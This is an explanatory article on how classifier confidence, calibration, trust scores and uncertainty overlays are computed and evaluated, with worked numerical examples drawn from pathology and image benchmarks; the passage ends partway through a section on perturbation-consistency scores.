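# Trust scores and uncertainty overlays: showing where a machine-learning model is unreliable

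## What a model's confidence says and how it is checked

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. It returns a class for every input, even a blurred scan or a picture of something absent from the training data, and on the screen these answers look the same as good ones. Trust scores and uncertainty overlays are among the methods that try to show users which answers to doubt. Some of these methods attach a number to each prediction. Others give a range of values or a short list of classes instead of a single answer. For images, overlays draw the uncertainty on top of the picture, region by region. Much of the work concerns medicine, where a doubtful case can go to a doctor.

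Most of these methods build on, or compete with, the probability that a classifier already gives to the class it predicts. This top-class probability, which papers often call the maximum softmax probability, is the most common confidence score. A confidence score is any number used to rank a model's predictions from least to most likely to be correct.

### From raw outputs to probabilities

In *Communicating Model Uncertainty Over Space*, a 2020 Google PAIR essay about designing an interface for pathologists, Adam Pearce describes a model that classifies prostate tissue. The model cuts a high-resolution slide image into thousands of small square patches. It labels each patch as benign or as one of three cancer patterns: pattern 3, which might not need treatment, or the more advanced patterns 4 and 5. For each patch, it outputs a probability for each of the four labels, in that order. Pearce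 compares two patches with the outputs [.01, .02, .01, .96] and [.01, .02, .36, .61]. The model labels both as pattern 5, but the top-class probability is .96 for the first and only .61 for the second, which has a .36 probability for pattern 4.

The four numbers come from a step called softmax. The last layer of the network produces one raw output for each class, a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

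*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the logits for the doubtful patch are 0, 0.69, 3.58 and 4.11. Their exponentials are about 1, 2, 36 and 61, which add up to 100, so dividing each by 100 gives the probabilities [.01, .02, .36, .61]. Logits of 0, 0.69, 0 and 4.56 give the probabilities for the other patch. The two patches differ mainly in the logit for pattern 4, which drops from 3.58 to 0, while the logit for pattern 5 rises only slightly.

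The softmax calculation does not take into account how often the model is right. It produces positive numbers that add up to 1, even for an untrained network. Only training can make a probability of .61 correspond to a 61% success rate, and it does so only loosely. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, which is 0.49 for a probability of .61 and 0.04 for .96. A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can therefore lower the loss further by pushing its probabilities towards 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the effect of this in a 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on the same images rose because its probabilities had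 become less reliable.

People tend to ask three questions about a confidence score such as .96. The first is whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 96% of the patches with that score are correctly labelled. The second is whether the scores rank labels well, so that wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. The third is whether the score reflects familiarity, dropping when the input is unlike the training data. A model's scores can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so each needs its own test.

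### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the plain version: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure the departure from this, one sorts a test set into bins by top-class probability and compares, within each bin, the average probability with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many cases fall into each bin:

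ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In a made-up example, a model classifies 100 patches, which are sorted into two bins by confidence. The first bin holds 60 patches with an average top-class probability of .96, and 54 of them (90%) are correct. The second holds 40 with an average of .61, and 26 (65%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × .06 + 0.4 × .04 = .052. Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, the ECE doesn't show that the model is too confident in the first bin and not confident enough in the second.

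In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10% before any correction, and the 110-layer network reached 16.5%, all from overconfidence. Later networks have not always been overconfident, although the finding is often repeated as if it applied to all neural networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that several later designs were underconfident on familiar images when tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. On four sets of medical images, however, both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident should therefore be measured on one's own data.

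### Ranking, and the referral of doubtful cases

Failure detection means using a confidence score to separate a model's wrong predictions from its right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). A random score gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1.

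Suppose the model labels five patches. The three right labels have scores of .96, .90 and .61, and the two wrong ones have scores of .70 and .55. Pairing each right label with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right label has the higher score in five of them, all except .61 and .70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or .83.

In practice someone has to choose a cut-off. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, describe the usual arrangement in a clinic: the system computes a confidence score for each image, accepts the prediction if the score clears a threshold, and otherwise refers the image to a human expert. Raising the threshold leaves fewer cases to the model and, if the ranking is any good, fewer errors among them. The risk–coverage curve plots this trade. Coverage here is the share of cases that the model keeps, and risk is the error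 rate among those. (For intervals and prediction sets, "coverage" has an unrelated meaning: how often they contain the true value.) The five patches give this curve:

| Patches kept | Lowest score kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .96 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | .90 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | .70 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | .61 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | .55 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

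A perfect ranking would place all three correct labels first and keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure classifiers against this ideal and call the shortfall the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap occurs only at 60% coverage, because the mistake with confidence .70 ranks above the correct label with confidence .61.

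Real curves can be quite favourable. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, show one for a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. It errs on about 5% of all images, and on about 0.5% once it hands over the fifth with the lowest scores. A user can fix either side of the trade, setting a tolerable risk and asking for the highest coverage, or setting a minimum coverage and asking for the lowest risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the former route on ImageNet. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% on the images the model kept, which were almost 60% of the total. (An answer counted as an error only if the true class was missing from the model's five best guesses.)

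On these curves, a more accurate model starts from a lower risk, so its curve can look better even if its scores are no better at picking out mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore prefer the AUROC for comparing scores. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet models and find that the more accurate one could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while the less accurate one exceeded 95% whenever it kept fewer than half of the images.

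### Same ranking, different calibration

A simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues gives the clearest example of scores that rank predictions equally well but differ greatly in calibration. They drew 10,000 cases, gave each a random number *x* between 0 and 1, and let the prediction for that case be correct with probability *x*. Two models make identical predictions and differ only in their scores. Model 1 outputs *x*, so it is calibrated by construction. Model 2 outputs 0.9 + 0.1*x*, so all its scores lie between 0.9 and 1.

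The ECE was .02 for Model 1 and .45 for Model 2. Both models are right half the time, but Model 2's average score is .95, which accounts for the gap of .45. The AUROC was .82 for both, because multiplying every score by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change how the cases rank. A clinic that refers every case below .5 under Model 1 would refer the same cases under Model 2 with a threshold of .95. But if it took Model 2's scores at face value and reviewed only predictions below 90%, it would send nothing to a doctor, even though half the predictions are wrong.

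A model can be well calibrated and still rank its predictions badly, or vice versa. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay put. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of .95. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is .5 because identical scores can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. The second is right only 40% of the time, and its confidence is always .6 when it is right and .4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is .40, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1, so an investor who acts only on the .6 predictions avoids every wrong one.

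### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The network does not change. The chosen *T* is the value that gives the lowest average loss on the calibration set, a set of labelled cases from outside the training data.

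The method works without access to the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that dividing the logits by *T* is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 2 this means taking square roots. For the doubtful tissue patch, the roots of .01, .02, .36 and .61 are .10, .14, .60 and .78, which add up to 1.62, so the top-class probability falls from .61 to .78/1.62 = .48. For the confident patch it falls from .96 to .74. Both patches keep the label pattern 5, and the model's accuracy cannot change, because dividing the logits by a positive number leaves the largest one the largest.

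Temperature scaling is a small change with a large effect on calibration. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of Hekler and colleagues' underconfident ConvNeXt from .094 to .016. But Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as *T* shrinks towards zero, and the fitted model becomes totally certain of its predictions. This is a real danger when the calibration set is small.

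Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling does not affect failure detection. This is exactly true with two classes, because the top-class probability then depends only on the gap between two logits, and *T* scales every gap by the same factor, so the images keep their ranking by confidence. With three or more classes it is only approximately true, because the ranking can change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a counterexample with four classes. Image A has the probabilities [.45, .40, .10, .05] and image B has [.20, .20, .40, .20], so A ranks higher, .45 to .40. At a temperature of 0.3, the scores become .59 for A and .77 for B, so B ranks higher. A's score rises less because its two highest probabilities are close together.

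Researchers disagree about how much this reshuffling matters. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC across 523 ImageNet classifiers, and they call the benefit great. Rabanser and Papernot accept that it helps but consider the improvement inherently small. In their own tests on photographs in 100 classes, the ECE improved but the gap to the ideal ranking hardly changed. The 523-model study offers some support for this more cautious view, because models with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to improve, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. The most common reason for rescaling is to correct overconfidence, which requires a temperature above 1, so rescaling for that reason is unlikely to improve the ranking.

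### Inputs unlike the training data

To test how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, one can compute the AUROC with those two groups in place of right and wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate task from error detection. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top-class probability was 91%. That figure is absurd as a probability, but real digits mostly scored even higher, so the AUROC was .90. The separation was much weaker for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. Its average top-class probability on the weblogs was 93%, and the AUROC was .61, not far above chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the close resemblance between weblogs and newswire.

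Calibrating a model on familiar data does not ensure that its confidence stays accurate on unfamiliar data. Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a recent network called EVA, then corrupted the test images at five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, the scaled model's expected calibration error (ECE) was .018 and .034 higher than the unscaled model's.

### Several answers in place of one

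The methods so far estimate uncertainty from a single output. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, trained for the same task from different random starting points, by averaging the probabilities they give for each input. Suppose three networks give pattern 5 the probabilities .62, .60 and .61 on one patch, and .90, .55 and .38 on another. The average is .61 for both patches, but the networks disagree much more on the second, and that spread is a further sign of doubt that a single network couldn't provide.

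Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble using a single network with dropout layers. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. If it stays on after training, repeated runs of the same input use slightly different networks and give slightly different answers. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 runs per image, and Galil and colleagues used 30. The score can be the top-class probability of the averaged output or its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. This method avoids training several networks, as an ensemble requires, but multiplies the time that each prediction takes.

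Unlike temperature scaling, either procedure can reorder cases substantially. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, an ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap to the ideal ranking more than any other method. On medical images, Bernhardt and colleagues found no consistent advantage over the plain top-class probability.

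## How a trust score is computed

A trust score compares a new input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from those of the nearest other class. It therefore uses the labelled training data as well as the classifier's output, whereas temperature scaling, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout take their confidence scores from the classifier's outputs. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, arguing that a classifier "may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness". The method needs only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples, so it works with any kind of classifier, even one whose internal workings can't be inspected.

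### The ratio

A classifier's input is a list of numbers, such as measurements or pixel values, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. The distance from this point to a class is the distance to the closest training example of that class. The trust score divides one such distance by another:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

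Suppose a new input lies 0.5 from class A and 2.0 from class B. If the model predicts A, the score is 2.0/0.5 = 4. If it predicts B, the score is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25. If there is also a class C at a distance of 1.0, the score for predicting A drops to 1.0/0.5 = 2, because C is now the nearest other class. The score for predicting B stays at 0.25.

A trust score is above 1 when the predicted class is also the nearest one, and below 1 when another class is nearer. The score therefore compares the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of its closest training example.

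### Removing outliers first

One badly placed training example can distort the ratio. Suppose a stray example of class A, perhaps a labelling mistake, sits inside the cluster of class B. A new input is 0.2 from the stray and 0.3 from the nearest B example, and the model predicts A. The score is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which supports the prediction even though B examples surround the input. Without the stray, the nearest A example is 3.0 away and the score falls to 0.3/3.0 = 0.1.

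| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score if the model predicts A | Score if it predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stray | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Without the stray | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 |

To remove such strays, Jiang and colleagues first filter each class separately. For every example, they find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains *k* examples of its class, counting the example itself. A small radius means that many other examples of its class are nearby. They then drop the fraction α of the class with the largest radii and call the rest the high-density set.

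Suppose class A has 20 examples, *k* is 10 and α is 5%, so the filter drops one example. Nineteen of the examples form a cluster, and a ball centered on any of them needs a radius of less than 1 to contain ten examples. The remaining example is far from the cluster, so its ball needs a radius of 3.4. The filter drops that example because its radius is the largest.

The filter uses only density within a class, so it drops the same fraction whether or not the class contains any mistakes. A rare but genuine subtype with fewer than ten examples also has large radii, so the filter may delete it. If ten or more mislabelled examples lie close together, their radii are small and the filter keeps them.

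Jiang and colleagues fixed *k* at 10. They chose α by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the one that best identified errors. They report that the results were not very sensitive to either setting.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues also proved a theorem relating the score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for the given input. No classifier can have a lower expected error rate, but building the Bayes-optimal one would require the true probabilities, which nobody has. Under the theorem's assumptions, a high enough trust score implies that the model's prediction agrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a low enough score implies that it disagrees.

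Some of the assumptions are about the data. The training set must be large, and every class must have some chance of appearing in it. Most examples of each class must lie on a smooth surface, which can have far fewer dimensions than the input. The rest may be noise, if it makes up a smaller fraction of the class than the filter removes. The density of each class must also change in a regular way at the edge of its dense region.

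The theorem also assumes a margin γ such that, whenever an input's distance to one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to another, the nearer class is more probable. If γ = 0.2 and the training set is so large that errors in estimating the distances are negligible, a score below 0.8 implies that the model disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above 1/0.8 = 1.25 implies that it agrees. The theorem guarantees neither for scores between 0.8 and 1.25.

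The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that a clearly nearer class is the more probable one, which is what a user would want to check on a real dataset. The proof also shows that distances measured from a finite, noisy sample come close to the true ones. One part of the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(2*d*)), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* the number of dimensions of the surface. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.1 for two dimensions, 0.63 for ten and 0.91 for fifty, so the guarantee is of little practical help unless the surface has few dimensions.

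Even a model that agrees with the best possible (Bayes-optimal) classifier can be wrong. Suppose that, among tissue patches with a certain appearance, 55% are pattern 3 and 45% are pattern 4. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels all of them pattern 3 and is wrong 45% of the time. A model that does the same can have a high trust score on these patches despite that error rate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification, only that it can predict "when the classifier is making an unreasonable decision".

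### Inputs that the ratio handles badly

A point midway between two classes, 2.0 from each, has a trust score of 1 whichever class the model predicts. A point very far from all the training data also scores close to 1. For example, if it lies 300 from the predicted class and 303 from the nearest other class, its score is 1.01. The first point is ambiguous and the second is unlike anything in the training set, a difference that resembles the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The trust score hides this difference because dividing one distance by the other removes their scale, which is 2 for the first point and about 300 for the second.

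An unfamiliar input can still have a high trust score. If the model predicts class A, a point at distance 3 from A and 9 from class B scores 3, and so does a point at distance 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B. If neighbouring examples within each class are typically 0.1 apart, the first point is well outside both clusters. A warning system meant to catch unfamiliar inputs therefore needs the distance to the predicted class as well as the ratio.

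The score has no upper limit. A case that is 0.01 from the predicted class and 2.0 from the nearest other class scores 200. An exact copy of a training example from the predicted class has a distance of zero to that class, which makes its score infinite. The score is a ratio of distances, not a probability, so a score of 4 doesn't mean that the prediction is four times as likely to be right as wrong. Attaching an error rate to a score requires calibration on a separate set of labelled cases.

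The trust score also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose each class has one training case, described by a patient's age in years and a blood value in grams per litre. A new patient differs from the class A case by 4 years only, and from the class B case by 1 year and 0.5 g/L. The distances are 4 and 1.12, so a prediction of class A has a score of 1.12 / 4 = 0.28. If the laboratory reports the same blood values in milligrams per decilitre, the difference of 0.5 becomes 50, the distance to B becomes 50.01 and the score rises to 12.5, although the patient and the prediction are the same.

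For images, distances between raw pixel values are a poor guide, because shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixels but not its content. Jiang and colleagues point out that distances can instead be measured in a compressed version of the data or in a layer inside the classifier. Distances in a layer are usually more meaningful because inputs that the model treats alike tend to lie close together there. But if the network represents a wolf almost as it represents dogs, the nearest examples will also be dogs, and the wrong prediction of "dog" will get a high trust score.

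### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of measurements. On each dataset they trained a neural network, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a logistic regression. They then ranked the test cases by trust score and computed the accuracy above each cut-off, much as on a risk–coverage curve. They also computed the share of errors among the lowest-scoring cases, again at a range of cut-offs.

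The trust score did better than the model's own confidence across these datasets and classifiers. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes, which ignores the model's prediction. In the example with distances of 0.5 and 2.0, that ratio is the same whether the model predicts A or B, whereas the trust score is 4 for one and 0.25 for the other. This suggests that much of the trust score's advantage comes from detecting predictions that don't match the class of nearby examples.

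Jiang and colleagues trained the same network for progressively longer on a dataset of handwritten digits, which raised its accuracy. The trust score still outperformed the model's confidence, but by less each time. They concluded that the score adds less when the model is already good.

Results on larger image datasets were weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested networks that correctly classified 99.07% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 95.45% of the house numbers in SVHN and 93.56% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They measured distances in each network's logits, in the layer before them, and in a version of that layer compressed to 20 numbers, and found little or no improvement over the model's confidence. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and where the network was 70.48% accurate, they call the outcome "essentially a negative result". The filter did not help on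 the image datasets either.

When discussing related work, the paper reports that later layers generally give better trust scores, but in its section on image experiments it reports little difference between layers. It claims in the abstract that the score consistently outperforms the model's confidence, but the experiments support only the narrower claim in the conclusion, that the score does so on data with a low or medium number of dimensions.

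### The Alibi implementation

Alibi, an open-source Python library from Seldon, includes a version of the trust score. According to the library's guide, *Trust Scores*, the method needs labelled training data, works best with a low to medium number of dimensions, and may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. In an example with measurements of iris flowers, Seldon deals with differences in scale by rescaling each measurement to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before computing scores. This would also remove the effect of units in the blood-test example.

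Alibi offers a second outlier filter, which removes training examples whose labels disagree most with their neighbours' labels. It compares examples across classes, so it can remove a small group of mislabelled examples that the density filter would keep. Jiang and colleagues included a similar filter in their code but did not test it.

According to Seldon's code reference page, *alibi.confidence.trustscore*, Alibi uses neither filter by default. It also measures the distance to a class by its second-nearest example instead of its nearest, which offers some protection against a single stray because the stray no longer sets the distance. Suppose the two nearest A examples are 0.5 and 0.9 away, and the two nearest B examples are 2.0 and 2.1 away. The 2018 definition gives prediction A a score of 2.0/0.5 = 4 if the filter removes none of these examples, while Alibi's default gives 2.1/0.9, or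 about 2.3. Because the settings can change the score, anyone who reports a trust score should report them too.

Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* computes trust scores for images using an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The auto-encoder reduces each digit from 784 pixels to 64 numbers, and the code measures distances between these compressed versions. The classifier mislabels several test images with a confidence between .8 and .9, but their trust scores are below 1. Ranking by trust score also usually gave a higher share of correct predictions than ranking by confidence. But the classifier is deliberately simple and only 88.6% accurate, so there were far more errors to detect than with the 99% accurate network of Jiang and colleagues.

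### Other scores with the same name

Later researchers have used the name "trust score", or something close to it, for quite different quantities, some further from the original idea than others. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) is close to the original, combining an input's similarity to its neighbours in each class with the classifier's own output.

*TRUST* (Harikumar and Rana, 2025) scores an image by changing it as little as possible until the network is almost certain of its original prediction, then comparing the network's internal features for the two versions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction. Scoring an image doesn't involve looking up training examples or considering a rival class. On patches of lymph-node tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, the network was right on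 83.5% of all patches and 93.5% of the fifth with the highest scores. Harikumar and Rana criticise the 2018 score for relying on dense regions of the training data, but they leave it out of their main comparison. Their method can take several seconds per image.

*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes two scores for random forests, together called RF-ICE. Both measure closeness by how often two cases end up in the same final branch of a tree. The first score, the expected classification rate, is the weighted share of nearby training examples that the forest classifies correctly, where each example is classified only by trees that did not train on it. If three neighbours have weights of .5, .3 and .2 and the forest classifies the first and third correctly, the rate is .7. A high rate means that the forest does well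 in that neighbourhood, whatever classes the neighbours belong to. The second score, Conformity, is more like the 2018 ratio. It divides an input's closeness to one class by its closeness to all the others.

A composite trust score combines several warning signs into one number. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model that predicts nitrogen oxide emissions. The score's inputs are the distance from the training data, the model's total uncertainty, the disagreement within an ensemble and a confidence value that the network learns to produce. A second model uses these to predict the size of the emissions model's error, and a further step converts the predicted error to a score from 0 to 100. In one sample report, a prediction receives a score of 65, or "medium" trust, with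 reasons such as moderate disagreement between models.

Potts and colleagues had emissions measurements for only one of 57 turbines. On that turbine, the average error rose from 0.22 for high-trust predictions to 0.77 for medium and 1.11 for low. But of its 6,473 predictions, only 68 had medium trust and four had low trust. On the other turbines, where about half of the predictions had medium trust, nobody could check the ratings against measured emissions.

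A simpler approach is to take a weighted average of the signals. Hariri and Fischer (2026) do this in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*, for devices that compute with physical systems, such as light-based or chemical ones. Their score averages four values between 0 and 1: confidence, absence of noise, absence of drift from calibrated behaviour, and freshness. With the default equal weights, the system accepts an output that scores .75 or above, rejects one below .35, and sends anything in between for further checks.

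In a sum like this, good signals can offset a bad one. An output with full confidence, no noise, the maximum possible drift and perfect freshness scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = .75, so the system accepts it. In simulations, where the other signals were rarely perfect, the rule still reduced unsafe acceptances from about 61.5% to 5.0%, partly by accepting fewer outputs. Hariri and Fischer did not test it on physical devices.

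The same value has a different meaning on each of these scales:

| Score | Range | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (Jiang and colleagues) | 0 upwards | The predicted class and the nearest other class are equally far away |
| TRUST (Harikumar and Rana) | −1 to 1 | The features of the original and altered images point in the same direction |
| RF-ICE expected classification rate (Rhodes and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | The forest is right about every nearby training example |
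| RF-ICE Conformity (Rhodes and colleagues) | 0 upwards | The input is as close to one class as to the others |
| Turbine rating (Potts and colleagues) | 0 to 100 | Trust is almost as low as possible |
| Weighted average (Hariri and Fischer) | 0 to 1 | Confidence and freshness are perfect, with no noise or drift |

Rescaling all trust scores to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, because they measure different things. TrustLens, a small software library, even gives its "Trust Score" from 0 to 100 to a whole model rather than to a single prediction. Researchers can still fairly compare how well two scores for individual predictions detect failures if they apply both to the same predictions.

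## Whether trust scores find errors better than the model's own probability

In independent tests, neither the trust score nor other alternatives have consistently beaten top-class probability at finding errors. Distance-based scores have advantages in some settings, mostly where the model's own probability is poor or missing.

### Nine scores on medical images

In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. The datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinas. The breast ultrasound dataset had 780 images, and the retina dataset had almost 89,000.

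Four of the scores were top-class probability, the trust score, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three networks. DOCTOR is calculated from the sum of the squared class probabilities, and a lower sum means more doubt. The sum is .92 for a patch with the output [.01, .02, .01, .96] and .50 for one with [.01, .02, .36, .61]. ConfidNet is a second network trained to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Laplace and SWAG approximate an ensemble by drawing slightly different sets of weights for the same network. DUQ requires a specially trained network and measures an image's distance from the centre of each class.

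None of these scores consistently beat top-class probability across the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the test with two other network designs, leaving out the three scores that needed the most computation, and got the same result. Top-class probability had an AUROC (the chance that a right prediction outranks a wrong one) above .75 on every dataset, well above random guessing. But when the cut-off was set to accept 80% of the right predictions, a very high share of the wrong ones also passed on most datasets.

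The trust score did well on four datasets but fell significantly behind on TissueMNIST (kidney cells) and RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays). Bernhardt and colleagues measured its distances in the network's second-to-last layer. When they plotted the training images by their values in this layer, the classes overlapped more for these two datasets than for the others.

Where classes overlap, the trust score depends on small chance differences in where the training examples lie. If the nearest examples of classes A and B are .50 and .52 away, a prediction of A scores 1.04. Adding an example of B at a distance of .45 would lower the score to .90. Top-class probability should be less sensitive to a single example, because the network learns from all of them together.

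### Why each research field had its own winner

Many papers report beating top-class probability, even though it seems hard to beat. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, attribute this to the division of the work among four research fields, each with its own tests and baselines.

Researchers in misclassification detection measured how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, almost always on familiar kinds of images. Those in selective classification used risk–coverage curves, also mostly on familiar images. Those studying predictive uncertainty often used measures that mix ranking with calibration and apply only to probabilities. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection tested whether a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which is a different task from finding errors. For example, if a classifier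 of apes and bears correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed, an out-of-distribution test might still count rejecting that image as correct. It might also count accepting a familiar bear as correct, even if the classifier mistook the bear for an ape.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields on images that included familiar ones, corrupted ones, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all cut-offs. No method beat top-class probability across this range of images. Either the plain version or one averaged over dropout runs was best or close to best on everything except entirely new classes. On photographs from wildlife cameras, ConfidNet had an AURC of 14.3%, against 6.2% for plain top-class probability.

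The trust score was not among the methods, but a related score was. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of a class, allowing for how the features vary and move together. These are the AURCs for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better:

| Test images | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 1.4% | 2.1% |
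| New subtypes of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance helped with two of the three sets of new classes but did worse on everything else. Testing on only those two sets would have made it look like the best method.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can weaken the baseline. The usual 32-bit precision rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so those cases can't be ranked against each other. This affected 82% of the images for a transformer on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC of top-class probability from .95 to .86. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision avoids most of the problem. If a new score beats a transformer's 32-bit probabilities, part of its lead may therefore come from rounding.

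### More accurate models can look like better judges

The choice of measure can also mislead, because some scoring methods change the classifier. In the tests by Bernhardt and colleagues, ensembles raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%. That gain alone could have made the ensembles' scores look better on a risk–coverage curve.

This effect can be large. Suppose one model is wrong on 2% of cases and gives them random scores, while another is wrong on 20% but scores every error below every right answer. The first has an AURC of about 2.0% and the second about 2.1%, so the model with random scores rates slightly better. This is reasonable if the aim is to have few undetected errors, but it does not show which score is better at finding them.

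Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced a convolutional network with a transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 98.8%, and the AURC of top-class probability fell from 0.56% to 0.10%. The AUROC rose only from .937 to .949, so most of the improvement in AURC came from the transformer making fewer errors.

The AUROC has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 images wrong and its scores have an AUROC of .80. A new training method then makes it fail on 10 more images, which get the ten lowest scores. If the rest of the ranking stays the same, the AUROC rises to .90, because half of the errors are now easy to find. But the model is worse. Even after a doctor takes over the ten lowest-scoring images, it makes 10 errors on the remaining 90, as many as the old model made on all 100.

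In its original evaluation, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this result. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 6.7% for dropout and 7.3% for ConfidNet, so a user of the dropout model would face fewer undetected errors.

Applying every score to the same predictions avoids both problems. When a method changes the predictions, the comparison should also include its accuracy and the error rate at the coverage the user wants.

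### Checking whether predictions survive small changes

Since 2022, researchers have kept looking for information that top-class probability misses. One idea is that a prediction is doubtful if a tiny change to the image alters it. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* with six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and 1 minus the average shift in top-class probability. If five of the six changes preserve the label and the probability shifts by .06 on average, the score is (.83 + .94)/2, or about .89.

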